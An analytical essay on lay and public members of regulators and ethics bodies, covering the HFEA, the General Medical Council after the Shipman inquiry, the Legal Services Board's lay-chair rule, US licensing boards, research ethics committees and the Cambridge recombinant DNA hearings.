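The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee carried out the first thorough parliamentary review in 2005. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*, the committee wrote that the Act and the HFEA were struggling with advances in technology and had not kept pace with medical practice and social attitudes. But it found the Warnock report's foundations sound, including the view that embryos deserve some legal protection but do not have human rights.

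Governments have tried to remove the HFEA more than once. One planned to merge it with the Human Tissue Authority but dropped the plan in 2007. Another proposed in 2010 to divide its work among larger health bodies, then backed down after a consultation, and an independent review advised against a merger in 2013. The HFEA outlived these proposals and reached its 30th birthday in 2021 (Cave, 2023, *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*). Its survival is weak evidence that the lay majority works, since the people who fought for the HFEA mostly wanted to keep specialist staff and a dedicated law.

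The complaint now is that the law is too old. In November 2023 the HFEA published proposals for reform, including a wider range of penalties for clinics that break the rules and more freedom to adapt the law to new science. It has good reason to want the penalties. The Licence Committee's chair told colleagues in March 2026 that his committee had a limited range of powers, and suspending a licence, the obvious threat, can leave patients stranded in the middle of treatment. According to the HFEA, the health department's chief scientific adviser agreed in 2026 that the regulator worked effectively under a 35-year-old Act.

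The government has not acted on the proposals. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the laws ministers planned to introduce, left them out, and the HFEA's chair called this disappointing. None of the proposals would weaken the lay majority, which has attracted little controversy compared with the 14-day limit.

The limit is under pressure because embryologists can now grow human embryos for longer than they could in 1984. In 2016 two teams grew them for about 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In November 2024 the HFEA decided to recommend a new limit of 28 days, which would let scientists study a period of development that they can hardly observe now. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been examining the limit separately, and in May 2026 the HFEA's chief executive expected its report that autumn.

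### Whether lay members share the regulator's outlook

Opponents of embryo research have long objected that the exclusion test still leaves a board that mostly agrees with the people it licenses. Lay members may never have worked in a clinic, but they have agreed to help run a system that licenses embryo research and IVF, and someone who thinks either is gravely wrong is unlikely to apply. Ministers choose the members, and British governments of both main parties have wanted the country to do well in the life sciences.

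Some of the HFEA's record fits this account. At the end of 2025, 89% of licences were for the maximum length, and during that year the HFEA took no enforcement action and no clinic appealed. Its recommendation of 28 days is stronger evidence, because a body with a lay majority asked Parliament to double the limit that was supposed to reassure the public. The Act does little to prevent this. It tells ministers making appointments to consider the value of having both men's and women's views inform the Authority's work, but it doesn't mention religion or moral outlook. The government had deliberately sought a range of both for Warnock's committee.

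Members' views may also change after they are appointed. The Warnock committee reported that, whatever its members' original feelings, "our feelings changed and were modified as work progressed". A supporter of lay seats would call that learning, while an opponent would call it a regulator winning over its critics.

The HFEA's defenders can answer that Parliament decided in 1990, after years of open argument, that embryo research should be legal within limits. Members are there to apply that decision, and a board that kept reopening it would be taking over Parliament's job. Opponents of the Act can lobby MPs, as they did in 1990, 2008 and 2015. A clean enforcement record could also come from good compliance. The HFEA does suspend licences, though rarely. In January 2026 its Licence Committee granted a three-year licence to a clinic it had suspended less than two years earlier. The HFEA can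 also tighten its rules. It has asked experts to check whether the more than 2,000 conditions for which it allows embryo testing are all still serious enough, now that treatment has improved.

This reply works for licensing decisions, where the law has already fixed the main limits. It works less well when the HFEA advises on what the law should be, because the members' own moral views count there and nobody has made sure that those views differ. In 1984, seven of the Warnock committee's 16 members signed public dissents about embryo research. Nothing in the HFEA's appointment rules would make a split like that likely today.

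## Lay members at the regulators of doctors and lawyers

Parliament gave the HFEA a lay majority from the start. Doctors and lawyers had governed themselves for generations, so lay members could only join their regulators by taking seats from the professionals.

A serious argument for self-regulation was that it often takes a surgeon to tell whether another surgeon was careless or unlucky. The state let the profession decide who could join and who had to leave, and in return the profession promised to remove its dangerous members. Outsiders had no good way to check whether it kept that promise, but in Britain a run of medical scandals persuaded ministers that doctors had not kept it. No single scandal had the same effect for lawyers, but many people had come to think that the rules suited lawyers better than their clients.

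### How doctors lost their majority on the General Medical Council

In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry led by Dame Janet Smith, a judge, later estimated that he had killed about 250. In 1976 a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions for pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. The General Medical Council (GMC) closed its case against him with a warning letter, and he went on practising without restrictions.

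Smith's fifth report, in December 2004, concluded that the GMC had largely looked after doctors when its job was to protect patients. She blamed this partly on doctors electing most of the council's members, who could easily come to see themselves as the profession's representatives.

Lay members probably wouldn't have stopped Shipman, who escaped notice mainly because he could certify the deaths of his own victims. The inquiry's evidence on the GMC's general habits supports reform better than the murders do.

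The government's February 2007 white paper, *Trust, Assurance and Safety*, proposed that professionals should no longer outnumber lay members on the health regulators' councils, and that members should be independently appointed rather than elected. The table shows how the GMC's council changed. Its first large cut, in 2003, followed an earlier scandal over children's heart surgery in Bristol.

| Period | Members | Doctors | Lay members | How doctors got their seats |
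|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | 104 | 79 | 25 | Doctors elected 54; universities and medical colleges chose 25 |
| 2003 to 2008 | 35 | 21 | 14 | Doctors elected 19; educational bodies chose 2 |
| 2009 to 2012 | 24 | 12 | 12 | Independent appointment |
| From 2013 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Independent appointment |

Equal numbers of doctors and lay members give doctors more power than professionals have at the HFEA, since neither side can win a vote without help from the other. The chair can also be a doctor, such as Dame Carrie MacEwen, an eye surgeon who took the post in 2022. Ending elections may have mattered as much as changing the numbers, because doctors appointed by a panel don't have to please voters.

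The equal split between doctors and lay members may not last. In 2021 the Department of Health and Social Care proposed replacing the health regulators' councils with boards of executive and non-executive directors chosen for their skills. Such boards would have less reason to reserve a fixed number of seats for doctors or lay people. Ministers had not made this change at the GMC by December 2024.

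### The lay seat on a fitness-to-practise tribunal

Members of the GMC's council don't judge individual doctors. When a complaint looks serious, two case examiners, one a doctor and one lay, decide whether to send it to a hearing. The 2007 white paper proposed a fully independent body to run the hearings, and Parliament created one in 2008, but a later government abolished it before it heard a case. The GMC instead set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service in 2012. It is part of the GMC but separate from the staff who investigate and prosecute.

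A tribunal normally has three members, including at least one doctor and one lay person. It decides first whether the GMC has proved its allegations, then whether they show that the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired, and finally what to do. It can take no action, impose conditions, suspend the doctor for up to 12 months or strike the doctor off the register. The chair is often a lawyer, who normally counts as lay, so a tribunal may have two lay members and one doctor.

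The tribunal loses less expertise under this arrangement than it might seem to, because expert witnesses can explain what a competent doctor would have done. It must also consider whether the public would still trust the profession if the doctor carried on working, and a medical degree doesn't help much in judging that.

In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) coded two years of British tribunal decisions and five years of decisions by the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners. The British tribunals were harsher on doctors who had committed serious misconduct. The Tennessee board let some doctors keep practising after they had traded drugs for sex or sold forged prescriptions. Doctors hold a majority of its seats, as they do on almost every American medical board.

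The result fits the idea that doctors go easy on one another, but it can't show what the lay members contributed. British tribunals also have more legal expertise and more detailed guidance on penalties. Allensworth and Gallagher point out that American courts can overturn a board's penalty on appeal but can't increase it. In Britain, the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, can ask the High Court to replace a decision it thinks too lenient. A British tribunal therefore has a reason to be strict regardless of who sits on it.

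Mixed tribunals are also sometimes more lenient than the regulator. In 2017 one suspended Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy. The GMC persuaded the High Court to strike her off instead, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August 2018.

### Lawyers and the Legal Services Act

Before 2007, the Law Society both represented and regulated solicitors, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. The *Legal Services Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) list many others with some part in regulating legal services, including the Home Secretary and the Archbishop of Canterbury. Sir David Clementi reviewed the system for the government in 2004 and agreed with ministers that it was too complex and not accountable enough. A white paper subtitled *Putting Consumers First* followed in 2005.

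The Act put the Legal Services Board above the existing regulators. The board has a chair, a chief executive and between seven and ten other members. The chair and a majority of the board must be lay. The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, must consult the country's most senior judge before appointing ordinary members. Ordinary members can serve at most two terms of five years.

Lay status helps make the chair independent of lawyers, but not of ministers. When the post came up in 2013, the Lord Chancellor wanted someone passionate about regulation that was "as light touch as possible", according to Counsel, the barristers' magazine.

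The Act left the front-line regulators in place but required them to separate regulation from their work representing the profession. The Law Society regulates through the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and the Bar Council through the Bar Standards Board. Parliament told the Legal Services Board to write the rules for this separation. The first rules, made in December 2009, required a lay majority on each regulator's board and allowed the chair to be either a lawyer or a lay person.

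### The dispute over lay chairs

In October 2013 the Legal Services Board proposed requiring the chairs to be lay too. It thought the regulators were still too close to the lawyers they oversaw and that this was holding up reforms, especially those meant to increase competition. The chair mattered most because chairs have more time and staff support than other members and can steer discussion.

Seventeen organisations replied. Fourteen were regulators or professional bodies in the law, and 12 of those opposed the change. The only clear support came from two consumer groups and an accountants' association. The Legal Services Board went ahead on 20 February 2014 and gave its reasons in *Chairs of regulatory boards* (2014). Sitting chairs could finish their terms. The Board's chairman, David Edmonds, said the change was no criticism of any current or past chair.

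The Board conceded that it had no quantifiable evidence for the proposal, which was "a matter of judgement" based on nearly four years of overseeing the regulators. It said direct proof that a chair's profession affected a regulator's decisions was "very unlikely to exist", because nobody could observe what the same regulator would have decided under a lay chair. It accepted that a profession could capture a lay chair too, but thought a chair from the profession was more likely than an outsider to be swayed if a professional body denounced a policy.

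The Bar Standards Board replied that the Legal Services Board usually insisted on evidence when regulators wanted to change something. The complaint was fair, because the Legal Services Board could have gathered some evidence itself. The regulator of chartered legal executives had had a lay chair since 2008 and the regulator of licensed conveyancers since May 2010, while lawyers chaired the regulators of solicitors and barristers. The Legal Services Board assessed these bodies and ruled on their applications to change their rules, so it could have compared how often each had gone against its own profession. The comparison would have been weak, because the regulators were few and very different in size, but better than nothing.

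The Board's worst argument was that its opponents had not shown that a professional chair could not be biased. Legal Futures' *LSB to impose controversial lay chair requirement on regulators* called this tortuous, and it does put the burden of proof on the wrong side. But the opponents had little evidence either. The City of London Law Society pointed out that nobody had shown a lawyer in the chair obstructing a regulator's independence, but that doesn't show it never happened.

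The Costs Lawyer Standards Board, a small front-line regulator, thought a lay majority was enough, according to Legal Futures' *Gulf opens between profession and consumer groups over LSB lay chairs proposal*. Lay members could already outvote a lawyer in the chair. The counter-argument is that a chair has influence before any vote, over which subjects come up and how long the board spends on them. I find this plausible, but the Legal Services Board had hardly given its earlier rule requiring lay majorities time to work. The Bar Standards Board had only had a lay majority since January 2012, 21 months before the proposal for lay chairs.

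The Midland Circuit, a barristers' association, complained that the rule requiring a lay chair would "limit the pool of available talent". The Bar Standards Board objected that its panel might have to turn down the best candidate because she was legally qualified. The Legal Services Board answered that judges must be lawyers, and that nobody thinks this prevents their appointment on merit. The comparison is imperfect because a legal qualification helps a judge do the job, whereas never having been a lawyer doesn't in itself give a chair any skill.

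The Act's lifelong exclusion of anyone who has been a lawyer rules out few candidates, since most people who could run a board have never been one. But it doesn't quite fit the problem, because a non-lawyer who had spent ten years lobbying for the Law Society would still be eligible. Two regulators suggested rules that would fit better. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers would have barred only practising lawyers, and the Costs Lawyer Standards Board would have restricted candidates with past ties to the professional body.

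**Public confidence.** The Legal Services Board also hoped that lay chairs would reassure the public. In a YouGov poll of 2,113 adults in December 2013, 23% said that lay-only chairs would give them more confidence in the regulators, 24% said less, 38% said it would make no difference and 15% didn't know. The Board published the figures and said that polling was only one input to its decision. Even so, the figures largely undermine this argument, at least as a prediction of how people would feel when they heard about the rule.

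The most useful reply came from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which thought that how the chair and members were appointed mattered most. Under the 2009 rules, the professional bodies appointed the members of the regulators' boards, including the lay members, though they had to hold an open competition. A lay chair chosen by the Law Society would be a weak safeguard against the Law Society's influence. The Legal Services Board accepted this argument and opened a second consultation on giving the regulators more control over appointments.

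Lay chairs took over at the regulators of solicitors and barristers in 2015. The Solicitors Regulation Authority still had one in 2023, when the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with tens of millions of pounds of its clients' money missing. The Legal Services Board commissioned a review, which concluded in October 2024 that the regulator had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. One failure isn't enough to tell whether lay chairs make regulators more independent, but a regulator can be independent of lawyers and still miss a fraud.

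### Studies of public members in the United States

The United States offers more boards to compare, because each state licenses doctors, nurses, hairdressers and many other workers through separate boards. Americans usually call the lay members of these boards public members. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) reviewed the membership set by law for all 1,790 state licensing boards and found that licence holders controlled nearly all of them.

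A single lay member may do little to keep a regulator from favouring its profession. North Carolina's dental board had one consumer, one dental hygienist and six practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people without a dental licence to stop whitening teeth, a service dentists also sold. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates can be sued under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

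The main statistical study of medical boards, Law and Hansen's *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), compares state boards from 1993 to 2003 to see what was associated with higher rates of discipline. Boards with more staff disciplined doctors more often, but the share of public members had no clear effect.

Allensworth and Gallagher think this is weak evidence about self-regulation. Doctors dominated every board in the sample, so Law and Hansen could only compare boards with few public members to boards with somewhat more. Public members in a minority may also conclude that they are supposed to defer. Both points are sound, but the second implies that minority seats may achieve nothing. Law and Hansen's study is reasonable evidence against adding one or two outsiders to a board of doctors, but it is no evidence about a lay majority like the HFEA's.

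The rate of discipline is also a hard outcome to interpret, because a high rate could mean that a board is strict, that its state has more bad doctors, or that it has enough investigators to find them.

Graddy and Nichol (1989), in *Public Members on Occupational Licensing Boards*, studied how public members affect the regulatory reforms that legislatures pass, rather than how they affect discipline. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a legislature that wants to reform licensing is also more likely to put public members on the boards.

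The same problem affects the figures on hairdressing and beauty work. The Center for the Study of Economic Liberty's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) ranked state boards by how far the industry controlled them. In the eight states where it had most control, qualifying took 50 calendar days longer than the national average. Public members had a majority in only a few states, including Arizona, which had changed its law that year. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for looser licensing, cites Arizona State University figures that put required training at about 340 days where the industry had least control of boards and 435 where it had complete control.

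That is a large difference, and one would expect public members to matter here, since hairdressers already in business gain directly from keeping competitors out. But the Center calls its evidence preliminary. Legislatures often set training requirements, so a strong trade association could have won both the long courses and the seats on the board. A better test would compare Arizona's requirements before and after 2020 with those of states that did not change their boards.

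Vacant public seats could explain some of the weak results. A 1975 Wisconsin law requires public members, but the Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* found at least 27 boards or councils breaking it and 11 with no public member at all. A study that counts the seats required by law, rather than the members actually serving, would make public members look less effective than they are.

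A board's professional members may also be unusually loyal to their trade. In dozens of states, governors must choose industry members from lists that the profession's association draws up, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (2022). The foundation litigates against licensing rules, so it has a reason to highlight the worst examples, but a public member has a harder job with colleagues chosen this way than with independent professionals.

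Public members' knowledge may also matter. Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that public members held at least a quarter of the votes on nearly half of the state medical boards, but that more than half of the public members had no measurable medical background, including in patient safety. States could look for public members who know the field but are still outsiders, such as patient safety campaigners. Former hospital managers also know the field, but they are among the people whom public seats were meant to balance.

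The harshest criticism of these seats is in *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), which examined the legal and medical boards of Georgia, California and Massachusetts. It called the addition of citizen members a "cosmetic change" that might make the public more willing to accept the boards but would not ensure that they served the public interest. Where lay members are a small minority, the later figures on medical discipline give no reason to disagree.

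## Lay and unaffiliated members of research ethics committees

Studies of American medical boards count how many doctors each board disciplines, but they can't show what the public members did at meetings. Researchers know more about the lay and unaffiliated members of research ethics committees, because they have interviewed these members and, in the United States, recorded committee meetings. These members are usually a minority too, so the research helps show whether a few outsiders can achieve much among experts.

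### What a committee decides

A UK committee judges whether a study's likely benefits outweigh the risks and inconvenience to participants, and whether the researchers have a proper way of getting informed consent. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), it can give a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion with conditions or an unfavourable one. It has 30 days to give its first answer. If it asks the researchers for more information, it has ten days from their reply to decide.

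The committee relies on the information researchers provide and does not investigate it. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the study, is accountable for the quality of the science, and the medicines regulator has the main legal responsibility for safety. A committee that reviews drug trials must still have members who can together assess the science. But much of its work is deciding whether the risks are worth taking and whether volunteers will understand them, and a lay person can debate both questions.

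An Ebola vaccine trial shows how quickly a committee can consider an application. The World Health Organisation declared an emergency on 17 May 2026 over the Bundibugyo species of the virus, which infected hundreds of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 24 June, researchers at the University of Oxford applied to start an early-stage trial of a vaccine, according to the Health Research Authority's *Ebola vaccine fast-track review* (2026). They used a fast-track scheme that lets applicants book a committee meeting in advance and send their papers later than usual. The London Brent committee considered the trial five days after the application, while the medicines regulator carried out its own review.

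*Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, an ethnographic study from 2021, describes an ordinary meeting of an NHS committee. Two members who have read the application closely lead a first discussion. The chair collects the questions, the researcher comes in to answer them, and the committee then deliberates until it reaches an opinion.

The London Brent committee gave the vaccine trial a favourable opinion after receiving further information. The HRA's *BD-Ebov-01* (2026) dates that opinion 10 July, but the HRA's news report dates the final opinion 13 July and announces that the first volunteer has already had the vaccine.

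Ethics committees publish a summary and the outcome of each review, but not what the committee asked, who asked it or whether anyone disagreed. They meet in private. Observers may attend if the chair and the applicant agree, but they sign a confidentiality agreement, see only the agenda and cannot speak. Anyone who wants to know what lay members contribute has to interview them or get permission to record meetings.

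### Membership rules in four countries

Until April 2026, at least a third of the members of a UK committee reviewing drug trials had to be lay. *Schedule 2 Additional Provisions Relating to Ethics Committees* (2015) reserved at least half of these lay places for people who had never been health professionals, helped to run clinical research or sat on the board of a health care body. The HRA called these members "lay plus". The other lay members could include people who managed or monitored clinical research, according to the HRA's *Share your views on the people who review health and social care* (2023). A committee of 18, the largest the law allowed, therefore needed at least six lay members, including at least three who were lay plus.

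The 2025 amendments abolished the one-third quota and the split. The table compares the old and new UK rules with those of the United States, Canada and Australia.

| Rules | Smallest committee | Lay, unaffiliated or community members required |
|---|---|---|
| UK drug trials, to April 2026 | Seven at a meeting | A third of the committee, half of them lay plus |
| UK drug trials, since April 2026 | Five | One lay member at each meeting |
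| United States | Five | One non-scientist and one unaffiliated member, who may be the same person |
| Canada | Five | One community member with no affiliation to the institution |
| Australia | Eight | Two community or consumer members with no paid affiliation to the institution |

The UK has dropped its lay quota for the committee as a whole, but the smallest lawful meeting now has a slightly larger lay share. A meeting of seven could previously go ahead with only one lay member present, and a meeting of five now needs one. The law would allow a committee of 18 with a single lay member, although the committee could not review a drug trial at any meeting that member missed.

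This gives the Health Research Authority (HRA) a practical reason to keep appointing several lay members. In *Research Ethics Committees that review clinical trials*, the HRA told applicants that it still intended to arrange meetings of at least seven members and did not expect the change to affect current committees. According to HRA figures for April 2026, lay members make up about 31% of committee members in England, or roughly four per committee. That is just under the old third, but the new definition of a lay member is stricter about former health professionals, so the two shares aren't quite comparable.

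In the United States, most institutional review boards belong to the university or hospital whose research they review, so affiliation matters more than it does in England. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to have at least one member "whose primary concerns are in nonscientific areas" and at least one who has no other affiliation with the institution and no close relative affiliated with it.

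The two requirements are separate, but one person can satisfy both. A local bus driver with no connection to a hospital would be both a non-scientist and unaffiliated. The hospital's lawyer could fill only the non-scientific seat, and a retired chemist from another city could fill only the unaffiliated one. If the bus driver's wife were a nurse at the hospital, he would no longer count as unaffiliated but could still sit as the non-scientist.

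Klitzman (2012) reports in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, accepted this double counting, and suggests that it may run against the purpose of the rules. A board of five could then consist of four of the hospital's own scientists and the bus driver. Appointing different people to the two seats doesn't solve the problem, because a board with the lawyer and the chemist would meet both requirements without having any member from outside both the hospital and science.

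Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the review board at Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist. He had spent 25 of those years as a scientific member of review boards, and had once worked at Ochsner. He saw his scientific background as an advantage, and it probably was one, but he was the wrong person to rely on for a layman's reading.

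According to the HHS's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist under 45 CFR 46*, the two federal agencies that oversee most institutional review boards define "non-scientist" differently. The Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections give different definitions and examples, even though their regulations are worded almost identically.

Of the American rules, those on prison research come closest to reserving a board seat for the people affected. The eCFR's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved* requires the board to include a prisoner or a suitably qualified prisoner representative. Most of the other members must have no association with the prison apart from their seats on the board.

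The 2007 edition of Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research called for two lay people, a man and a woman, with no affiliation to the institution and no current work in medicine, science, law or academia. That test would have excluded the practising lawyers and academic ethicists who can count as lay in Britain. The 2023 edition calls for people who bring a community or consumer perspective, which shifts the emphasis from excluded occupations to what members can contribute. Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement also uses the term "community member". Unlike an exclusion test, such a label raises the question of which community the member is supposed to speak for.

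### Whom the members represent

American boards have struggled with that question. Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, interviewed 46 board chairs, directors, administrators and members between 2007 and 2009. He approached every fourth institution on a list of the 240 that received the most federal money for medical research, and leaders at 34 of those 60 agreed to take part. Only seven interviewees were ordinary members, and only one of those held a non-scientific seat. The study is therefore good evidence of how people who run boards see community members, but weak evidence of community members' own views.

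The people running the boards were often unsure who these members should be, and boards tended to find them by word of mouth. One board's community members included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. The chair valued both but doubted that the rule was meant for people like them. Another board trusted an American Indian member to advise on research with Native communities, then found that the member knew little about the subject.

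One chair was pleased that ministers on his board told their congregations about the good work the researchers were doing, which helped recruit volunteers. Klitzman points out that this isn't the purpose of the seat and could create a conflict of interest. Even an outsider with no financial tie to a hospital can end up promoting its work.

Klitzman cites an earlier study by Anderson, which found that 16 such members at 11 institutions were just as uncertain. They didn't know whom they represented and thought their colleagues should show them more respect.

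Members of UK research ethics committees must use their own experience and ethical judgement, so a teacher on a committee doesn't have to speak for teachers. The Health Research Authority's recruitment policy makes this a little less clear by also requiring members to reflect the views of the public, including patients and carers. A lay quota isn't the only way to get those views, because doctors and other expert members can be patients or carers themselves. In the authority's 2024 survey of people involved in its work, 32% reported a chronic health condition and about 30% had caring responsibilities.

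### How often they speak and what they raise

The best evidence of what community members do comes from recordings of board meetings. Lidz, Simon and colleagues studied boards at large American medical research centres for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). They taped 17 meetings that community members attended, coded the transcripts, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

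Most boards give each application to one or more members who read it closely and present it to the rest. Community members were rarely the primary reviewer and told the interviewers they were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than others in the same position. They played a much greater role when the board hadn't assigned them the application.

Those results make more sense given how little most members say. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) draws on meetings at eight of the 25 American academic medical centres with the most federal research money. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed a great deal, and everyone else contributed little. A quiet community member may therefore be behaving like any other member without one of those roles. Community members are at a particular disadvantage because they are rarely made primary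 reviewers, which would give them a reason to talk.

Candilis and colleagues concluded that smaller boards might work equally well, which gives some support to the UK's reduced quorum. But a committee that shrinks by removing the people who speak least may lose the lay members it most needs to hear from.

Not all American boards keep community members from being lead reviewers. One of Klitzman's interviewees said that community members sometimes led reviews because the board preferred not to give that role to doctors or scientists. English committees probably use lay people as lead reviewers more often than the boards that Lidz and colleagues observed, since anyone who wants to be a chair or vice-chair is expected to have led a review, and lay members hold about a third of those posts.

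Community members assigned to review a study were more likely than other assigned reviewers to raise confidentiality. When they joined the discussion of a study they hadn't been assigned, they focused on what the consent form told volunteers. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientist's view of the research more than they represented a community.

The point about confidentiality doesn't match what unaffiliated members have said about themselves. Klitzman describes a study by Rothstein and Phuong in which unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses on the boards to list protecting privacy among the things that mattered most to them. One possible explanation is that lay people can spot privacy problems in an application without training, whatever their priorities, while questions about the dose of a drug are harder for them to ask.

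### Whether they change decisions

This evidence doesn't show that committees with lay members reach different decisions. Lidz and colleagues taped only meetings that community members attended, so they couldn't compare these with meetings held without them. Even a comparison of votes would miss much of any difference, because committees often change a study by asking questions and setting conditions before approving it.

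One chair in Klitzman's study said his board gave extra weight to community members when choosing between asking for minor changes and putting off a decision. If the consent form wasn't clear, the board put the study off. This gave community members real power over researchers who wanted to start work, but the evidence here is one chair's account of a board he was evidently proud of.

The HRA could learn more by choosing at random which applications have a lay person as one of the two lead reviewers, then comparing the committees' questions, conditions and opinions. Its 64 committees each hold ten full meetings a year, or 640 in all. Lay members would still attend the meetings on the other applications and might influence those decisions, so the trial would measure the effect of their leading a review, not of their being present. Who leads a review is also the easiest part of the arrangement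 to change.

### The consent form: a limited role or a useful one

The most common finding is that lay and community members concentrate on consent forms. Allison and colleagues, whose survey Klitzman cites, found that non-scientists were more likely than scientists to see reviewing these forms as their major role.

Some of the boards in Klitzman's study gave community members only limited parts of an application to review, particularly the consent form, and treated even that as a formality. Critics can reasonably see this as a way of sidelining them. The scientists on such a board decide whether the study should happen, while the community members only help make the form readable. A board hardly needs a voting member for that, since it could pay a few people to read the forms.

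In the recordings from the centres that Lidz and colleagues studied, community members talked most about consent when nobody had given them the application to review. At least at those centres, then, the board's allocation of work can't be the whole reason for their focus on consent. Consent is also one of the main things that a committee has to check. A chair told Klitzman that doctors know what all the words in a consent form mean, which makes it hard for them to read it as someone who left school early would.

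A poster from UMass Medical School on the same research programme, which planned to observe two meetings at each of ten large centres, reported that committees spent less time than expected on the wording of consent forms and focused mostly on reducing risk and on the quality of the research. If that is typical, lay members' work on consent forms covers something their colleagues tend to neglect.

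Lay and unaffiliated members are not ideal readers of consent forms, though. In a survey of 32 non-scientific and unaffiliated members by Sengupta and Lo (2003), also summarised by Klitzman, 72% held advanced degrees. A law professor who enjoys improving consent forms will make them clearer, but he is a poor guide to what a frightened patient with little schooling will understand. Testing the forms on people like the intended volunteers would show this more directly. UK committees can press for something similar, because they consider whether researchers involved the public in designing the study.

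Lay readers also can't easily see what a form leaves out. They may notice that a sentence about liver damage is confusing, but if the form doesn't mention liver damage at all, it takes someone who knows the drug to object.

The role is useful but narrow, and it is a better reason to have lay readers than to give them votes. The best argument for full membership is that researchers can ignore a hired reader's comments more easily than those of a committee whose approval they need. Members can also move from questions about the consent form to questions about the study itself. For example, a member who asks why the form mentions twelve hospital visits may really be asking whether the researchers need that many.

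### Intimidation and isolation

Of the 32 people Sengupta and Lo surveyed, 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their boards, and 78% wanted more education for the role. The sample is small, from 11 boards, and "at times" could mean once in several years. However, these members had served for an average of 8.4 years, and the survey missed anyone who had resigned because the scientists were rude, so the figure for all current and former members could be higher.

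Members without scientific training can feel intimidated even when their colleagues aren't rude. A long-serving administrator told Klitzman that because she wasn't a scientist or doctor, "sometimes I think my questions are stupid". She didn't think her colleagues looked down on her, but she felt out of place in a room of white men in white coats. Klitzman attributes part of the problem to the rule itself, which gives seats to people without scientific training even though the documents they must read are hard to understand without it.

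Being the only outsider must make this worse. The American rules allow committees with a single outsider, and so do the UK's new ones, although English committees currently have several lay members. No study cited here compares boards with one community member to boards with four, so common sense is the only basis for expecting numbers to matter.

American boards told Klitzman that they also had trouble finding, training and retaining these members. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, a survey of 84 committee chairs with a low response rate, reports the same difficulty in Brazil, especially with community representatives. A committee that keeps losing its lay members will usually have inexperienced ones, who are the least likely to contradict a professor.

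### Remedies

Training is the most common remedy. Duke University's boards have offered mentors, a monthly drop-in session for questions, recorded lectures and online modules, according to the trade article *Expert tips for retaining community members*. Duke also sends community members to national conferences. White's *Enhancing the contributions of community IRB members* describes a workshop that the University of Southern California and the US Department of Energy held in December 2010 on how to help community members speak freely. UK committees require both lay and professional members to complete set training. Before appointing volunteers, the HRA checks that they can carry out a simple ethics review.

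Lay members want training and need some of it, but the more they learn about clinical trials, the less they read a consent form as a patient would. After ten years on a committee, a lay member may know a good deal about research regulation. UK members normally have to move to a different committee at that point, which breaks up cosy relationships but doesn't undo what they have learned. A sensible compromise would be to teach new members how the committee works and what they can demand, and to leave the pharmacology to their colleagues.

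Changing how meetings run might do more. Klitzman found that some chairs regularly ask community members for their opinions. A chair could also ask them to speak first, before the specialists have framed the discussion. This costs nothing and doesn't rely on the least confident person to interrupt.

In Ireland, a working group of the PPI Ignite Network, which promotes patient and public involvement (PPI) in research, studied the obstacles to seating patients and the public on ethics committees. The group met online four times between April and July 2024, according to the network's *Key considerations for PPI membership on Research Ethics Committees* (2025). Two of the group's 12 members were patient or public contributors. All 12 had experience of ethics committees or governance boards, so the group could better explain what happens to members who join than why other people never apply.

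Committees rarely know whether any of these measures work, because an attendance list shows only who attended. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* recommends checking minutes or recordings for voices that are missing from the discussion, and regularly asking members whether their colleagues listen to them. Asking members is easy to start. Recordings would be more reliable, since a polite member may not want to complain about the chair, but researchers might object to having discussions of their unpublished work recorded.

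## Community members on gene technology and biosafety committees

Research ethics committees protect people who volunteer for a study. Work on genetically modified microbes can also endanger people who live near the laboratory and have not consented to the risk, so some biosafety committees reserve seats for community members. An early test of the idea took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

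### The Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms might be, so scientists agreed on precautions at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its June 1976 guidelines largely on these precautions. The guidelines sorted experiments by the containment they needed, from P1, the lightest, to P4. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory.

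*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory became a matter for the city. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to hear the university's internal debate. After a newspaper story followed, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Vellucci enjoyed fighting the universities, but he reasonably asked whether the work would be safer in a remote P4 laboratory than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities.

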